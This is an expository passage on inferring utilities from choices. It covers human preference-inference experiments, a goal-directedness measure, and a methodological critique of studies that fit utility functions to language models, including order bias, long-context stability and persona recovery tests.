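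Asking people some questions twice gives a rough estimate of how accurately any predictor could predict their choices. Suppose people give the same answer both times to 80% of repeated two-option questions, without remembering their first answers. If all the questions are equally hard, people choose their usual option 89% of the time, so no predictor can be right more often than that. If people always answer some questions the same way and answer the rest at random, the limit is 80%. A learner that correctly predicts 78% of choices is therefore doing well.

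### How people infer preferences from choices

Psychologists have used utility learners as models of how people work out what others want. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp gave 43 students 47 cards. Each card showed one or more bags of candy and marked the bag another person had picked, which always contained a target candy, x. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked x.

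The learner adds up the utilities of the candies in each bag, applies the logit rule, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the utilities from the choice. Its prior for each candy is a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. If every candy had a utility of exactly 4, someone would pick a bag with only x over a bag with four other candies about six times in a million, so that choice is strong evidence that the person likes x. Picking x and three other candies over a single different candy is weak evidence, because nearly everyone would do it.

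Jern and colleagues compared four ways of turning the learner's calculations into a ranking:

| Decisions ranked by | Average error, in places |
|---|---|
| Expected utility of x | 2.3 |
| Probability that x is the favourite candy | 2.3 |
| How surprising the choice is | 7.0 |
| How probable the choice would be if x were the favourite | 17.8 |

An arbitrary order would be off by about 15 places. The last method does so badly partly because it gives a high rank to decisions with only one bag on offer, where everyone is certain to take that bag whether or not they like x.

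The researchers also tried models that don't use utilities and instead combine surface features of a decision, such as the number of candies the person turned down. For most students, such a model needed at least four features to match the accuracy of the first method in the table. For 14 of the 41 students in the analysis, even a weighted sum of all ten features was less accurate than that method.

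The fit was worse when electric shocks replaced the candies and another 42 students judged which shocks the person found tolerable. The average error was 6.7 places for the expected-utility method and 4.3 for the favourite method. The students also disagreed more. Of the 39 in the analysis, 20 belonged to groups that one of these two methods fitted best, nine to groups that surface features fitted better, and ten to no group.

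In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) later found that people don't expect others to maximise utility perfectly. This supports including a noisy choice rule in a model of what onlookers assume.

The choosers in these experiments were hypothetical and had no utilities to recover, so the results are not evidence that the learner recovers people's utilities. Even a perfect match with the students' rankings would have shown only that the learner draws the same conclusions as the students. The results are more relevant to Armstrong and Mindermann's point that people seem to share assumptions when they judge one another's wishes. For candy, 33 of the 41 students gave similar rankings, but agreement was much lower for shocks.

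### Whether there are utilities to recover

A utility learner returns an estimate even if the choices came from tossing a coin. A tester who didn't build the agent should therefore ask whether a utility function describes its behaviour at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. They measure how much it helps compared with random guessing. For a single decision, the score is

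max over β of the average of [ln P(choice) − ln(1/n)],

where P is the logit rule's prediction from a given utility function and n is the number of options.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse finds cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. With the best value of β, the logit rule predicts this probability exactly, for a log loss of 0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the highest possible score, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score is meant to reflect how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, but they mention a version that gives a mouse that always runs away a negative score.

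Goal-directedness differs from completeness, which is the share of the gap between random guessing and the best attainable score that a utility function closes. For the mouse that follows the cheese 80% of the time, the utility function is 100% complete, because nothing else about the mouse's choices can be predicted. The mouse's goal-directedness is 28% of the maximum, because many of its choices are unpredictable.

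When nobody knows the system's goal, the measure takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. The class has to be limited, because otherwise any behaviour would fit some utility function, and a mouse that always turned left out of habit would count as fully goal-directed. If the class includes only utility functions that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese, that mouse scores 0. A short record of choices also inflates the score, unless the tester computes it on held-out choices.

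### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have utilities, and that these become more coherent as the models get larger. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". They typically asked each question ten times, and they used both orders of the options.

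They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an outcome's utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it picks x 69% of the time. An outcome can therefore have its own level of noise, which the logit rule with a single β doesn't allow.

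To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues predicted the preferred option in held-out pairs. The accuracy, which they plot but don't state in the text, rises steadily with the size of the language model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

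These results are good evidence that the answers are not random. But the outcomes in the held-out pairs also appear in the pairs used for fitting, so the results don't test predictions about new outcomes. Many pairs are also easy to predict, since guessing that a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike takes little knowledge of its values. In a harder test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

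Accuracy is also a weak test of the paper's best-known figures, its exchange rates between lives. The researchers fitted curves of the form u(N) = a · ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 0.3 for both countries, a rate of ten corresponds to a gap of 0.69 in utility between equal numbers of lives. If the true gap were 0.89, the rate would be nearly 20. Both gaps predict the same preferred option when the numbers are equal, so accuracy on those pairs can't show which gap is right.

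### Order effects and long contexts

One objection to this kind of study is that the answers depend on how the question is asked. In some comparisons, GPT-4o mostly answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50% preference, and found that averaging predicted held-out choices much better.

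The improvement is real, but a simple position bias would produce it too. Suppose a model prefers x by 0.5 on the logit scale and has a bias of 3 towards whichever option comes first. It picks x 97% of the time when x is first and 8% of the time when x is second, which averages to 52%. Without the bias, it would pick x 62% of the time, so averaging hides most of the preference and makes the model look indifferent. Adding a position term to the choice rule would recover the 0.5. A tester could also simulate biased and indifferent choosers to check whether the fitting method can distinguish them.

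Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether preferences stay the same in a long context. They put the questions after long records of software repair from the SWE-bench benchmark, and the fitted utilities were highly correlated with those from questions asked on their own. The team then followed seven outcomes through ten checkpoints, revealing more of the technical material each time. For GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

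If those slopes are per checkpoint, the steepest amounts to a change of about 0.6 over the run, on a scale from about −3 to 3. That is small, though it could reverse a preference between two outcomes with similar utilities. The software material was unrelated to the outcomes, so the test shows that irrelevant text hardly changes the utilities. It doesn't show that they would stay the same after arguments or new experiences. The test would be more convincing with a comparison run in which the tester changes the model's instructions halfway through. If the fitted utilities changed then but not otherwise, the tester would know that the method can detect a change.

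### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites several studies in which language models' choices varied with the order of the options, the way the models were asked and the persona, or in which stated preferences failed to predict later behaviour. The paper's own test compares answers to isolated questions with choices in games.

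Three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games lasting one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one game, players contribute to a shared benefit. In another, they contribute to avoid a shared loss, and in the third, they draw on a common resource that can run out. The fitted utility function has weights for money, for equality and for the environment, plus a number for how much the model cares about its partner's money relative to its own. The choice rule has five further parameters:

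- how consistently the model picks the better action;
- how much it discounts later rounds;
- how often it looks only one round ahead;
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action;
- how often it chooses at random.

The method estimates all of these together by Bayesian inference. A small contribution to the shared benefit could mean that the model gives no weight to its partner's welfare, or that it didn't plan ahead, and the estimates reflect that uncertainty.

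The same models answered fifteen sets of choice questions, most of them established instruments from research on people. Without a persona, they valued their partner's money about as much as their own in these questions, but gave it almost no weight in the games. A model fitted to their answers predicted that they would take less for themselves in the final round than they did. Nothing is left to plan in that round, so poor planning can't fully explain the mismatch. The mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from utilities fitted to isolated questions. It doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, who studied other language models and a much wider range of outcomes.

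Abels and colleagues tested predictions on held-out game scenarios, keeping all repetitions of a scenario together. They also gave the language models personas with intended weights, such as caring only about the environment. Allowing the fitted weights to differ from the intended ones improved predictions in every game, even when the choice-rule parameters were refitted in both cases.

Models fitted in one game also predicted choices in the others. They usually matched or beat the accuracy of a planner that had the intended weights and almost always took the best action. Their advantage in log loss was larger, but mainly because the planner gave almost no probability to any action except the one it ranked highest. The test carried over the weights and the choice-rule parameters together, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the weights. Carrying over each separately would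 help to show this.

The paper acknowledges that fitting preferences and mistakes together doesn't guarantee a unique way of separating them. It also doesn't report a recovery test on simulated choosers, though it compares the fitted weights with the personas' intended ones, which is the closest it comes to such a test. The correlations were high, between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games, but the fitted money weights were nearly the same (0.47 and 0.48) where the intended ones were 0.33 and 0.50.

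The intended weights are also an uncertain standard. The language models received only a description in words, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether giving the environment "particularly strong consideration" means a weight of one half.

A recovery test would make some of the discrepancies easier to interpret. For the persona that cares only about the environment, the average fitted weight was 0.88 in the shared-benefit game and 0.99 in the shared-loss game, but only 0.42 in the common-resource game. The language models may have followed the instruction less closely there, or choices in that game may contain too little information about this weight, which would pull the estimate toward 0.29, the value the method's prior gives with no data. A tester could simulate choosers with an environmental weight of exactly 1 in the same common-resource scenarios and fit the method to their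 choices. An estimate near 1 would show that the method can recover this weight from the game when its assumptions hold, so the low figure would more likely reflect how the language models behaved. If the estimate were near 0.42 instead, the low figure would be little evidence about their behavior.
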